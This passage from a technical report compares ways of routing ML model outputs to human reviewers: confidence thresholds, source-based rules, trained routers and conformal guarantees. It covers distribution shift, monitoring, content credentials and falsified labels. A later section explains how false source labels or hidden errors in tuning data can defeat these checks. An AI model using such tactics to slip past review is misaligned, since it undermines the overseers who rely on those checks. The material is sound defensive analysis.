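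Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin. An answer's margin is its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. They measured confidence as half the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.5 counts as zero and a probability of 0.88 as 1. With a threshold of τ, the system accepts right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of −τ or less, and defers everything in between. Accuracy on the accepted answers is therefore

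P(margin ≥ τ) / (P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)).

Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on 84% of this group. With τ = 1, the accepted answers include right answers for 50% of the group and wrong answers for 2.3%, so accuracy on accepted answers rises to 96%. If the curve is instead centered on −0.5, the model is right on 31% of the group. With τ = 1, the accepted answers then include right answers for 6.7% of the group and wrong answers for 31%, so accuracy on accepted answers falls to 18%. The threshold removes margins between −1 and 1 in both cases, but in the second case most of the remaining answers are wrong.

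They proved that for symmetric curves of this general kind, a higher threshold raises accuracy on a group if the model is right on at least half of it, and lowers accuracy if the model is right on less than half. In the portraits, the model was right on less than half of the worst group. Lopsided curves can behave differently, which may be why accuracy on the X-rays and bird photographs sometimes fell although the model was right on more than half of the worst group.

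The insurer's photographs are a mild case. The model is right on 70% of them overall and on 75% of the high-confidence ones, so raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy, but slowly. If the model were right on only 40% of photographs from some old phone, raising the threshold for that phone might still leave the insurer with mostly wrong answers. Sending all of that phone's photographs to human reviewers would be safer.

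A provenance rule could not have isolated the groups that Jones and colleagues studied, because the groups are defined partly by the correct label. A hospital could set aside all X-rays without a chest tube, but it would defer many healthy patients, since nobody knows which of those X-rays show fluid until someone has read them. Jones and colleagues instead tested a change to the model's training, using group labels to reduce the error of the worst group. This made accuracy more even across groups, and higher confidence thresholds then helped every group.

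### Overriding confidence for one source

The simplest way to combine the two signals is to send everything from one source to reviewers, regardless of confidence, and apply a confidence threshold to the rest. For the insurer, this works poorly with 1,000 reviews because photographs use up all of them. With 1,800 reviews, the insurer could defer every photograph and all the remaining low-confidence claims. That would catch 470 errors, the most that any ranking of the six groups could catch with that many reviews.

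An override needs few labels, because the insurer only has to show that confident answers from this source are wrong more often than those for the claims it would otherwise review. If it checks 100 high-confidence photographs and finds 25 errors, the 95% Wilson interval is about 18% to 34%, clearly above the 10% error rate of low-confidence web forms. The insurer has to sample only high-confidence photographs, because a high error rate among all photographs may come entirely from those the threshold already sends to reviewers.

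### A separate threshold for each source

Setting one threshold per source keeps the ranking within each source and corrects the comparison between sources. To minimize total errors, the insurer should set the thresholds so that the last claim it defers from each source has the same chance of being wrong. Many offices would rather promise the same average error rate for every source, which is a different goal. With only two levels of confidence, a 5% limit for each source would let the insurer accept all its web forms and its high-confidence scans but no photographs, and would require 1,300 reviews.

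Group-wise conformal prediction adds a guarantee to each group's error limit. It chooses a threshold from labeled examples of one group and assumes only that future inputs from that group resemble them. If the check is a Clopper–Pearson bound, as in the guarantees for a single threshold, passing a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 accepted answers, all of them correct. Guaranteeing three sources at once raises this minimum to 80 for each. Real samples contain errors, so they need to be much larger. The insurer's high-confidence scans have a true error rate of 4.7%, and the insurer would have to check about 14,000 of them for an even chance of showing that the rate is below 5%.

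In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arrange groups in a tree to reduce the number of labels needed. An insurer could have one threshold for all claims, another for photographs and a third for photographs from one phone. The system starts with the most specific group and falls back on a broader one if the narrow group has no valid threshold or its threshold rejects the claim. Groups with fewer than 30 labeled examples get no threshold of their own.

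The tests used multiple-choice questions and three small language models. When the mixture of groups changed, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. On a set of school science questions, the tree of groups kept two of the models within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage was 22 to 37 points lower. On a harder set, the method often accepted nothing. The improvement depended on grouping inputs by estimated difficulty. Without that level of the tree, the method exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, the same as a single threshold in that test, so adding groups does not help unless they separate hard inputs from easy ones.

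Skipping the guarantee reduces the number of labels needed but makes each threshold unreliable. Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to give a measured error rate of 5% on 500 requests, then applied it to 500 others. The error rate averaged just over 5%, but about half of the thresholds gave rates above 5%. With a formal test, they could certify more than half of the thresholds only when they had 300 labels per language, and then for only two of the three services. Even with separate thresholds, coverage for English was 17 to 19 points higher than for the average language. Translating each request into English before classifying it almost closed this gap at the original threshold of 0.9, without any labels from the other languages.

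Thresholds can also differ because some errors do more harm than others. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to extract facts about battery experiments from web pages and papers. Its threshold for a battery's chemistry and capacity is so strict that people review almost all of these entries, while descriptive details pass more easily. This follows from Chow's rule, and it would make sense even if the model were equally accurate on both kinds of entry.

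### Metadata as an input to an error predictor

The third method trains a model to predict errors from the score and the metadata together, as Kamath and colleagues did with passage length. In its simplest form, the insurer fits

log-odds of an error = a + b × (confidence) + (a constant for the source).

All sources share a and b, so each new source adds only one number to estimate. But the formula assumes that source has the same effect at every level of confidence. For the insurer, the odds of an error are 9 times higher for a photograph than for a web form at low confidence and about 24 times higher at high confidence, so one constant can't fit both. The formula still puts the six groups in the right order when fitted to the day's claims, and it catches 345 errors.

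Estimating the constant for a source takes about as many labels as the redundancy test, roughly 30 if the source differs from web forms as much as photographs do and several hundred if it is as close to them as scans are. Letting the effect of source vary with confidence again requires labels for every combination of source and confidence. Some combinations will contain very few examples, and Detommaso and colleagues found that multicalibration then fits noise. One of their remedies is to estimate each correction from all examples at or below a given score, rather than only those at that exact score. Tax and colleagues require at least 160 examples for every branch of their trees. Their method reduced multicalibration error by 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people but by only 4% on one of 30,000.

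An error predictor can use the input text as well as recorded metadata. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used the probability a language model assigned to each word of the input to predict whether the model would misread idioms and metaphors. Simple averages of these probabilities often identified no errors for the larger models, but more detailed features had some predictive value on all five datasets. If photographed claims lead to errors because glare garbles the text, a similar predictor might identify the garbled claims directly, and the source label would then add less information.

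## When the inputs change

An insurer that audits its claims in January and then writes a rule, sets a threshold or trains a router assumes that later claims will resemble the audited ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was tuned on and those it now receives. For sources the insurer already knows, the mix of sources can change while the claims from each stay the same, or the claims from one source can change. The insurer can see a new mix in its intake counts, but it may be able to detect a change within a source only through a new audit.

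### More photographs

Suppose a new phone app doubles the number of photographs from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, and the model's error rates stay the same. Daily claims rise to 11,000, and the model's errors rise from 640 to 940. The photograph rule now sends 2,000 claims to reviewers and catches 600 errors. The unchanged confidence threshold sends 1,200 claims and catches 370 errors.

Selective risk under the photograph rule stays at 3.8%, because the model still decides the same web forms and scans. With the confidence threshold, it rises from 4.1% to 5.8%, because the model now also decides another 800 high-confidence photographs and gets a quarter of them wrong. If the insurer had checked 2,000 high-confidence claims beforehand and promised an error rate of at most 4.9%, that promise would now be false, even though the model is as accurate on each source as before.

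The rule keeps selective risk steady only if the insurer can add another 1,000 reviews a day. With 1,000 reviews in total, reviewers could check half of the photographs and catch 300 errors, which would put selective risk at about 6.4%. If they instead checked 1,000 of the 1,200 low-confidence claims, picked at random, they would catch about 308 errors, and selective risk would be about 6.3%. Ranking claims by both source and confidence would catch 395 errors and lower selective risk to about 5.5%.

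An insurer that records sources can calculate all of this without checking any new claims, by multiplying the old error rate for each combination of source and confidence by the new number of claims in that combination. Rabanser and Papernot list this kind of reweighting among the remedies for shift. An insurer that records only confidence would see its deferral rate rise from 10% to 10.9% and could easily mistake this for ordinary variation. Recording sources is therefore useful even when an insurer routes claims by confidence alone.

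### Worse scans

Now suppose the number of photographs stays at 1,000, but an update to the scanning software blurs some digits. The error rate on scans rises from 10% to 25%, which adds 300 errors a day. Suppose also that the model has high confidence in all of these new errors, because it can't distinguish a blurred 8 from a clean 3.

| | Normal day | Twice as many photographs | Worse scans |
|---|---|---|---|
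| Photograph rule: reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 300 of 640 | 600 of 940 | 300 of 940 |
| Selective risk | 3.8% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Confidence threshold: reviews | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 270 of 640 | 370 of 940 | 270 of 940 |
| Selective risk | 4.1% | 5.8% | 7.4% |

The office's daily figures don't change. Reviewers still get 1,000 claims and find the model wrong on 30% of the photographs, or on 27% of the low-confidence claims. To find the problem, someone has to check scans that the model was confident about.

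Distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 25% one takes about 100 scans from before the change and 100 from after it, by the formula used earlier to compare two sources. If the insurer audits 50 random claims a day, about 10 of them are scans, so the second sample takes ten days to collect. The model makes 3,000 additional errors in that time. Auditing 50 scans a day instead cuts the delay to two days.

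If the model were instead less confident on the blurred scans, the 300 new errors would fall below the threshold, and the insurer would catch 570 of the 940 errors. The queue would grow to at least 1,300 claims, which would itself be a warning. The photograph rule would still catch only 300 errors.

A source can also change in how many of its claims deserve to be paid. The probabilities that a model computes depend on how common each right answer was in its training data. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which examines the stated confidence of models that read brain scans, raises this as one reason why a confidence threshold may work for one group of patients and fail for another. Suppose 10% of scanned claims deserved refusal when the insurer tuned its model, and 20% do now. The odds that any given claim deserves refusal go up by a factor of

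(0.2 / 0.8) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 2.25.

When the model gives a claim a 95% chance of deserving payment, the true chance is now only about 89%. The insurer can correct every score if it can estimate the new share of claims that should be refused, and if valid and invalid claims each still look the way they used to.

### Whether confidence falls when accuracy does

Rabanser and Papernot tested confidence on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used for cancer detection. The test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. Accuracy on the accepted images fell further below what a perfect ordering would give than it had on familiar data, and deferring the images the model was least confident about no longer left mostly easy ones. The same thing happened with artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, and the gap grew with the severity of the corruption.

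Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) ran a larger test on satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier to recognize types of land and scenery on the output of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Then they added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Nearly every model became overconfident.

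As the images got worse, deferring the least confident 10% improved accuracy on the rest by less and less. The benefit fell to zero, and for four of the models it became slightly negative in some conditions, where deferring images at random would have worked better.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. If a perfect confidence score deferred 10% of the inputs, all of them ones the model got wrong, accuracy on the rest would rise by about 9 points from 84%, but by only 3.8 points from 34% and 1.7 points from 15%. The sensible course is to stop using the model on images where its accuracy is as low as 15%. Satellite operators often publish an estimate of cloud cover with each image, so a rule could defer the cloudiest ones, although human reviewers would also fail on images where clouds hide the whole scene.

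Lehmann and colleagues also found that a model's calibration on clean images barely predicted its calibration under cloud. Across 16 models, the calibration rankings on clean and moderately cloudy images had a correlation of 0.07. Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs. Their internal representations changed less as the images got worse, which might explain why their confidence stayed high, but the encoders also differed in other ways.

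Other evidence is more favorable to confidence. In *On selective classification under distribution shift*, Cattelan and Silva evaluated 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Many had poor confidence scores until a simple rescaling of each image's logits fixed them. After that, selective classification got only slightly worse under shift, and the drop in the classifiers' accuracy was enough to explain the decline. This need not conflict with the satellite results. A score can rank answers almost as well as before while the model makes many more errors, and an unchanged threshold will then let more of those errors through.

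Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, removed information instead of distorting it. He gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with 6. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and Ortiz concludes that it does not recognize when it has too little information. But the confidence threshold still worked as a router should when its inputs get worse, accepting fewer answers while the error rate among them stayed at about 9%. It accepted 63.7% of the answers with up to 18 frames and 53.7% with 6. Some of the questions could be answered from a single frame, so high confidence on those was reasonable.

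### Trained routers on images of the eye

A trained router might degrade more than a confidence score when the inputs change, because it has learned where errors occurred in one particular dataset. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that destroys nerve fibers and can cause blindness. They trained on 70% of the images, used 20% to choose between models and kept 10% for testing.

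They compared two trained routers with five measures of uncertainty, all built on the same type of network. The first router was a one-stage network with "defer" as an extra label. The second was the two-stage method of Liu and colleagues, in which a small network sees the outputs of an ensemble and then chooses a label or defers. The measures of uncertainty were:

- the distance of the model's probability from 0.5;
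- disagreement among ten separately trained networks;
- disagreement among ten runs of one network with random parts switched off, known as MC dropout;
- disagreement among ten samples from a Bayesian network, which learns a range for each of its weights instead of a single value;
- disagreement among ten networks sampled from around the weights that training passed through, a method called SWAG.

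Neither router learned from clinicians' answers. Both treated deferral as equally useful for every image, so the study tests routers as predictors of the model's errors and leaves out what they might learn about the reviewer. The second router's loss for one image was

−log(share of the right label) − β × log(share of "defer"),

where β is a constant. Among similar images of which a fraction q show glaucoma, the loss is lowest when the shares for "glaucoma", "healthy" and "defer" are in the proportion q to 1 − q to β. "Defer" wins when β is larger than both q and 1 − q. With β at 0.9, the router should therefore defer whenever the likelier label has less than a 90% chance of being right. In theory it would have behaved exactly like a confidence threshold.

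In practice it did not. Wundram and Baumgartner scored the images that were not deferred by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma and the accuracy on healthy eyes. (A model that always answered "healthy" would have had an ordinary accuracy of 97%.) Both routers deferred the right images at first, but one got worse above a deferral rate of about 15% and the other above about 40%. A small change in the cost setting could also change the deferral rate greatly, and each new setting required retraining.

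The second router had learned to defer mainly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner call this an unwanted shortcut, and balanced accuracy penalizes it, but a clinic might disagree. The test set contained about 300 cases of glaucoma, and this router's model recognized 44% of them when the router deferred nothing. If the router deferred 200 of the 300 without regard to whether the model was right, balanced accuracy on the rest would stay the same, but the model would miss 56 cases instead of 168, because doctors would see the other 200.

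Deferring more of the ordinary images raised balanced accuracy, as it should, when the uncertainty measure was the model's own probability, the Bayesian network or SWAG. With MC dropout, deferral made balanced accuracy worse at every step.

Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or random noise to the test images, at five levels each. Blur made little difference to most methods. Under noise, the second router got worse as it deferred more, so it was deferring images that the model had classified correctly. The first router sometimes deferred fewer images when the penalty for deferring was reduced. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved with deferral, and the Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so close together that setting a threshold would have been impractical. The results often favor SWAG but give weaker support to confidence measures in general, since four of the five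 failed or were hard to use under noise.

The last test used real images from a camera that had supplied none of the training data. None of the models classified them acceptably, so comparing the routers would have been pointless. A rule that deferred every image from an unfamiliar camera would have sent all of these images to a doctor. Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge that they tested only two trained routers and one main dataset.

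The size of the shift also affects how much a trained router's performance falls. *LLM Router* (2026) describes a router that chooses among language models rather than between a model and a person. Trained on science and mathematics questions and tested on the humanities and social sciences, it lost 0.74 points of accuracy. When its training data left out an entire exam of very hard questions, it lost 11.43 points.

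### Film ratings over time

Doku compared rough equivalents of all three approaches on the same data. A model learned from users' earlier film ratings to predict later ones, and the system then dropped the predictions that seemed least reliable. One version used a kind of metadata, dropping users and films with few past ratings. A second trained a predictor of large errors, and a third measured disagreement among five models. The table gives the typical error of the remaining predictions, in stars.

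| How the system chose what to drop | None dropped | 10% dropped | 25% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Fewest past ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Largest predicted error | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 |
| Most disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

Counting past ratings helped a little at first and then did harm. According to Doku, a count measures how much data the model has, but the later errors came from changes in people's tastes. A similar count worked well when the problem was missing data, as with new users. Dropping 25% of the predictions for those users reduced the error from 1.057 to 1.012.

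Doku criticizes trained routers more strongly than this table warrants. He reports that a classifier trained to identify unusually large errors had an AUROC of 0.71 on the earlier ratings and 0.62 on the later ones, and concludes that past exceptions don't predict future ones well. But the rating model had been fitted to the earlier ratings, so it made different kinds of errors on them, and some of the drop might have occurred even if tastes hadn't changed. The trained predictor comes second in the table, and all the differences are small, at most 0.03 stars.

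### Scores designed for shifted data

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, proposed two confidence scores based on margins. One is the largest logit minus the second largest, which can rank inputs differently from the top probability. For logits of 3, 1 and 1, the top probability is 0.79 and the margin is 2. For logits of 3, 1.2 and −5, the top probability is higher, at 0.86, but the margin is lower, at 1.8. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of the margins.

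The insurer would gain nothing from this score. With only two labels, the top probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−margin)),

so a larger margin always means a higher probability, and both scores send the same claims to reviewers.

Heng and Soh start with a ratio, which is how common inputs like the new one are among those the model gets right, divided by how common they are among those it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is right equal this ratio multiplied by a constant, so ranking inputs by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by p in Chow's rule. One of their scores estimates the ratio by comparing the new input's distance, in the network's representation, to the nearest past inputs the model got right with its distance to the nearest ones it got wrong. To use this score, the insurer would need to keep a file of checked claims and compare each new claim with them.

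They tested the scores with CLIP on ImageNet and six altered versions of it, including drawings, sketches and corrupted photographs. On their measure, where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one, the top probability averaged 0.39, the margin 0.20, and the margin combined with the distance score 0.16. The improvement was tiny on product reviews, where the shifted test contained text unlike the training data. There, the top probability scored 0.401, the margin 0.410 and the best combination 0.387.

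The gain on images was just as large without any shift. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the best combination reduced the measure from 0.54 to 0.19. These scores seem better in general rather than especially resistant to shift. This fits Cattelan and Silva's finding that methods which help on ordinary data help about as much on shifted data.

Adding a distance score can also make routing worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested a simpler distance score on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, measuring how far each image was from the average of its predicted class. With 1,000 labeled images and a permitted error rate of 5%, the model could accept 84.8% of the test images using the entropy of its probabilities alone. Combining entropy with distance and the top probability reduced this to 80.6%. With 250 labeled images, the combination could not guarantee the 5% limit. Distance might have helped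 more on shifted images, which Gogulapati did not test, but an insurer using the combination would accept fewer inputs automatically every day in exchange for protection it might seldom need.

The standard corrections for overconfidence did little for the satellite models. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on clean images, as an office would have to, and the satellite-trained encoders' average calibration error under moderate cloud went from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat under moderate cloud but made at least one model worse under heavier cloud. A Gaussian process, a classifier that computes its own uncertainty, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images.

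There is theoretical reason to doubt that any repair can be complete, because a guarantee against every possible shift must either assume something about how the inputs can change or let the system decline some of them (*Learning When to Stop*, 2026). The insurer's photograph rule assumes that web forms and scans stay as they were, and the worse scans violate that assumption.

### How long a rule about a device stays right

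Sending everything from a source to reviewers protects the insurer against any change in that source. If the error rate on photographs rose from 30% to 45%, reviewers would still see all of them and selective risk would stay at 3.8%. With an uncertainty threshold instead, selective risk would rise to 5.8% if the model were confident in all the new errors. If phones improved and the error rate fell to 5%, reviewers would notice how rarely they corrected the model, and the insurer could retire the rule. The rule doesn't protect against changes in the sources it leaves to the model, because nobody reviews those inputs.

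Some evidence from breast screening suggests that a device's effect on AI performance can change quickly. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* examined a commercial AI program on images from a UK screening service. With a threshold set in advance, the program would have recalled about 48% of women for further tests, compared with the service's actual 5%. Adjusting the threshold to local data reduced this to 13%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines also roughly tripled the program's recall rate, so each software version needed its own threshold. Setting those thresholds requires a record of the software version as well as the machine's make and model.

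A change like this is easy to notice because three times as many women are called back. If the shift went the other way and the program cleared women with cancer, the lower callback rate would look like an improvement until the cancers appeared.

Thresholds based on past images may not work in live use either. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography program on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, with good results. The program then ran live at 12 sites on 9,266 cases, without affecting anyone's care, and the images differed enough from the earlier ones that it needed a new threshold.

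*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared three types of machine and found that giving each its own threshold reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Even then, at least twice as many cases would have gone to the radiologists' joint review as under ordinary screening. The study shows that the device matters at a given time, but not how long a device's threshold stays valid. The same update can also affect models differently. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* found that some models performed well and others generalized poorly after new software changed the images from an ultrasound machine.

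None of these studies tested a rule that sends everything from one device to a person. No published study appears to have run a provenance rule, a confidence threshold and a trained router on the same stream of inputs, with human reviewers, before and after a change. Doku's comparison comes closest in design, but it has no reviewers and uses the number of past ratings in place of a source. Claims that written rules keep working longer than confidence scores, or the reverse, therefore rest on indirect evidence.

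### Watching for change

Some changes happen on a known date. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends a full new validation when a laboratory switches to a different model of slide scanner, and a lighter check for an upgrade within the same model. It also suggests processing some slides on both the old and new systems and comparing the AI's output. The insurer could do the same by scanning 200 paper forms with both the old and new software. Because the forms are the same, any difference in the model's output would come from the update. Judging by the mammography upgrade, the lighter check should always include the AI's output, however minor the update seems.

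Hospitals have begun to monitor their inputs and outputs continuously to catch unannounced changes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* surveys the methods. One system, CheXstray, combines the metadata in X-ray files, the model's predicted probabilities and a numerical summary of the images into a single measure of drift. Such a measure doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can run on every input. In the insurer's case, it would quickly detect the additional photographs. It might miss the worse scans, because their number and the model's confidence in them stay the same, and only the summary of the images could reveal them. It also can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

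Little is known about how well monitoring works in daily use. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic and say few reports of practical experience exist.

Checking a sample of the model's answers measures errors directly. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals usually find mistakes by comparing one reading with another, which becomes impossible once the AI alone reads the X-rays it considers normal. It suggests that radiologists still read a random selection of those X-rays.

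The insurer can turn such a sample into an alarm with a CUSUM chart, a running total that builds up when errors are more frequent than expected. If reviewers check 50 random scans a day, they should find about 5 errors at the old rate of 10% and 12.5 at the new rate of 25%. Each day the insurer adds the number of errors found, subtracts 8.75 (the midpoint of 5 and 12.5) and resets the total to zero if it is negative. While the scans are normal, the total stays near zero. After the software update it grows by 3.75 a day on average, so an alarm set at 10 would go off after about three days.

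If those 50 checks come out of the 1,000 daily reviews, reviewers see 50 fewer photographs. They miss about 15 errors in those photographs but find about 5 in the scans, so the audit adds roughly 10 missed errors on a normal day. The bad scans would add 300 a day until someone noticed them.

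## What happens when labels are falsified

A software update can blur a scan by accident, but people who want a claim paid also have a reason to influence the router deliberately. They can put a false source label on an input, such as marking a photograph as a web form. Someone with access to the tuning data can replace its correct answers with false ones. Both are adversarial relabeling. A claimant can also change the model's confidence by altering the claim itself, without changing any labels.

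| What someone falsifies | Provenance rule | Confidence threshold | Trained router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label on an input | Sends the wrong claims to review | No effect | Harmed if it uses the source |
| Right answers in the tuning data | Covers the wrong slices | Sits in the wrong place | Learns the wrong comparison |
| Content of an input | No effect on which claims it defers | Accepts claims it should defer, or the reverse | Same as for the threshold |

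### Photographs labeled as web forms

Suppose 400 of the insurer's 1,000 daily photographs arrive labeled as web forms. If they are typical photographs, the model is wrong on 120 of them. The photograph rule sends only 600 claims to reviewers and catches 180 errors instead of 300, and selective risk rises from 3.8% to 4.9%. The confidence threshold doesn't use the label, so it still catches 270 errors.

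The false labels also leave 400 review places empty. An insurer that ranks claims by both source and confidence would fill them with low-confidence scans and web forms, and would catch about 315 errors. That is fewer than the 345 it would catch with correct labels, but more than it would catch by ranking on confidence alone. Even if every photograph were labeled as a web form, the insurer would catch 270 errors, because this ranking would select exactly the low-confidence claims.

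Assuming that the relabeled photographs are average favors the rule, because the claimants with the most to gain from a false label are those whose photographs would fail a review. If the model were wrong on 60% of the relabeled photographs, the photograph rule would catch only 60 errors.

An audit can reveal the fraud. The claims labeled as web forms now include 260 errors in 7,400, so their audited error rate rises from 2% to 3.5%. Detecting this increase takes about 1,800 claims with that label from before the change and 1,800 from after it, by the earlier formula for comparing two sources. An audit of 50 random claims a day would need about seven weeks to collect the second sample. Checking the labels is much faster. About 5.4% of the supposed web forms are photographs, so an auditor who opens 50 of them has a 94% chance of finding at least one photograph. The number of claims labeled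 as photographs also falls by 40%, but the same drop would occur if honest claimants switched to the web form.

False labels can also crowd the review queue. If 400 web forms arrived labeled as photographs, and reviewers checked 1,000 of the resulting 1,400 claims at random, they would catch about 220 errors instead of 300.

### Who assigns the label

The main defense is for the receiving system to assign the label itself. The insurer's software can detect whether a claim came through the web form or the upload page, and it can check whether a file contains typed fields or an image. It should record the source when the claim arrives and ignore any label the sender supplied. This matters even more for AI agents that use trust labels, because a false label on one input carries over to everything the agent derives from it.

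The receiving system can verify only what it observed. It can detect that a file is an image, but not whether the claimant took the picture or copied it from a website. The insurer needs a statement about the file's origin from whoever handled it earlier, and a digital signature makes such a statement hard to forge. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file and its label. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if the file or the label has changed since.

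The insurer needs a default rule for claims without a verified label. If it sends them all to reviewers, nobody gains by removing a label. But with 1,000 reviews a day, it can do this only if few honest claims lack a verified label.

### What content credentials prove

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for signed labels on media files. These labels, called content credentials, can record which camera or AI system made a file, when and where, and whether anyone edited it.

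Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the standard makes only two security claims. Software that checks credentials should detect tampering with them, and it should detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", which the standard leaves unprotected so that people can remove private details such as their location. The researchers concluded that the standard and its current implementations achieve neither goal.

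Validators don't have to check whether a certificate, which ties a key to its owner, is still in force. After a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the displayed date on a signed image without invalidating its signature. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, the location is in the exclusion range, the part of the file that the signature doesn't cover, and a validator displayed a false location without any warning.

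Unaltered files can also fail validation. An image from an Arizona state pilot program passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. An insurer that treated every failed check as fraud would therefore accuse some honest claimants.

Even a perfect signature would not show that a picture is truthful. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a review for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. A valid credential identifies the signer, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust that signer. A claimant could photograph a stranger's dented car with an untampered phone, and the credential would be valid.

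Young and colleagues also distinguish between strong and weak credentials. An ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance unless secure hardware protects its signing process. Version 2.3 of the standard added security levels to certificates so that validators can tell the difference. The camera model and date in an ordinary photo file are unsigned, and anyone can edit them. The strongest option in the review combines a credential signed in a secure environment with an invisible watermark that links back to the credential if someone strips the credential from the file.

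The two reviews differ on how far to rely on the standard today. Young and colleagues think it can support high-confidence results under defined conditions, while Golaszewski and colleagues advise against using it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The insurer can use credentials cautiously by treating a failed check as a reason to review a photograph, without exempting photographs that have valid credentials.

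### False answers in the tuning data

A false source label affects one claim, whereas a false answer in the tuning data affects every later claim that the resulting rule or threshold covers, until the next audit.

Suppose the insurer checks 384 photographs and the model is wrong on 115 of them, or 30%. If the insurer defers every slice with an error rate above 20%, someone who hides 39 of those errors brings the measured rate down to 19.8%, and the insurer never writes the photograph rule. Random mistakes have a different effect. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong at random, and the only answers are "pay" and "refuse", the measured rate for a slice with true error rate r is

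r + 0.05 × (1 − 2r).

The rate for web forms rises from 2% to 6.8%, while the rate for photographs rises only from 30% to 32%. Random labeling mistakes make good sources look much worse, but the bad sources mostly stay at the top of the list.

Falsified labels can also make a confidence threshold look safer than it is. If the model made 60 errors in 1,000 accepted answers, the insurer could not promise an error rate of at most 5%. But if someone hid 22 of those errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound would fall to 5% and the promise would appear justified. Formal guarantees do not protect against this. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states the guarantee for one standard way of choosing a threshold, and the stated probability accounts only for chance in drawing the tuning sample. If the recorded answers are false, the calculation bounds the error rate measured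 against those answers instead of the true error rate.

A trained router can be even more sensitive. In the earlier example of 100 similar claims, the reviewer's advantage was 0.08 and the review cost was 0.05. If a claim has only two possible answers and only the reviewer got it right, falsifying its label makes it look as if only the model did. Two such changes reduce the measured advantage to 0.04, which is below the review cost, so the router stops deferring these claims.

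Having a second person recheck a random sample of answers works well against widespread falsification. If 3% of the answers are false, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one false answer. Random rechecking works poorly against a few well-chosen changes, since rechecking half of a small tuning set would miss a single false answer half the time.

### What conformal prediction guarantees when labels are false

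The most precise results on false tuning labels concern conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For each tuning example, the system records the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and it sets a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new input, it keeps every answer whose probability reaches the threshold. If new inputs resemble the tuning examples, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right answer. Researchers call this share coverage, but this report uses "hit rate" to avoid confusion with the share of inputs that the model answers itself.

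An insurer could act on the model's answer when the set contains only "pay" or only "refuse", and send the claim to a human reviewer otherwise. The 90% would apply to all claims together, so the error rate on the claims the model decides could be above 10%.

Random false labels usually make this method too cautious. The model tends to give a false label a low probability, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, using images each labeled by about 50 people. When they tuned the threshold with one person's labels, about 5% of which differed from the correct ones, the hit rate was about 93% instead of 90%. They also proved that the 90% guarantee still holds under certain kinds of random noise, such as when a fixed share of labels changes at random and the model ranks the possible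 answers correctly.

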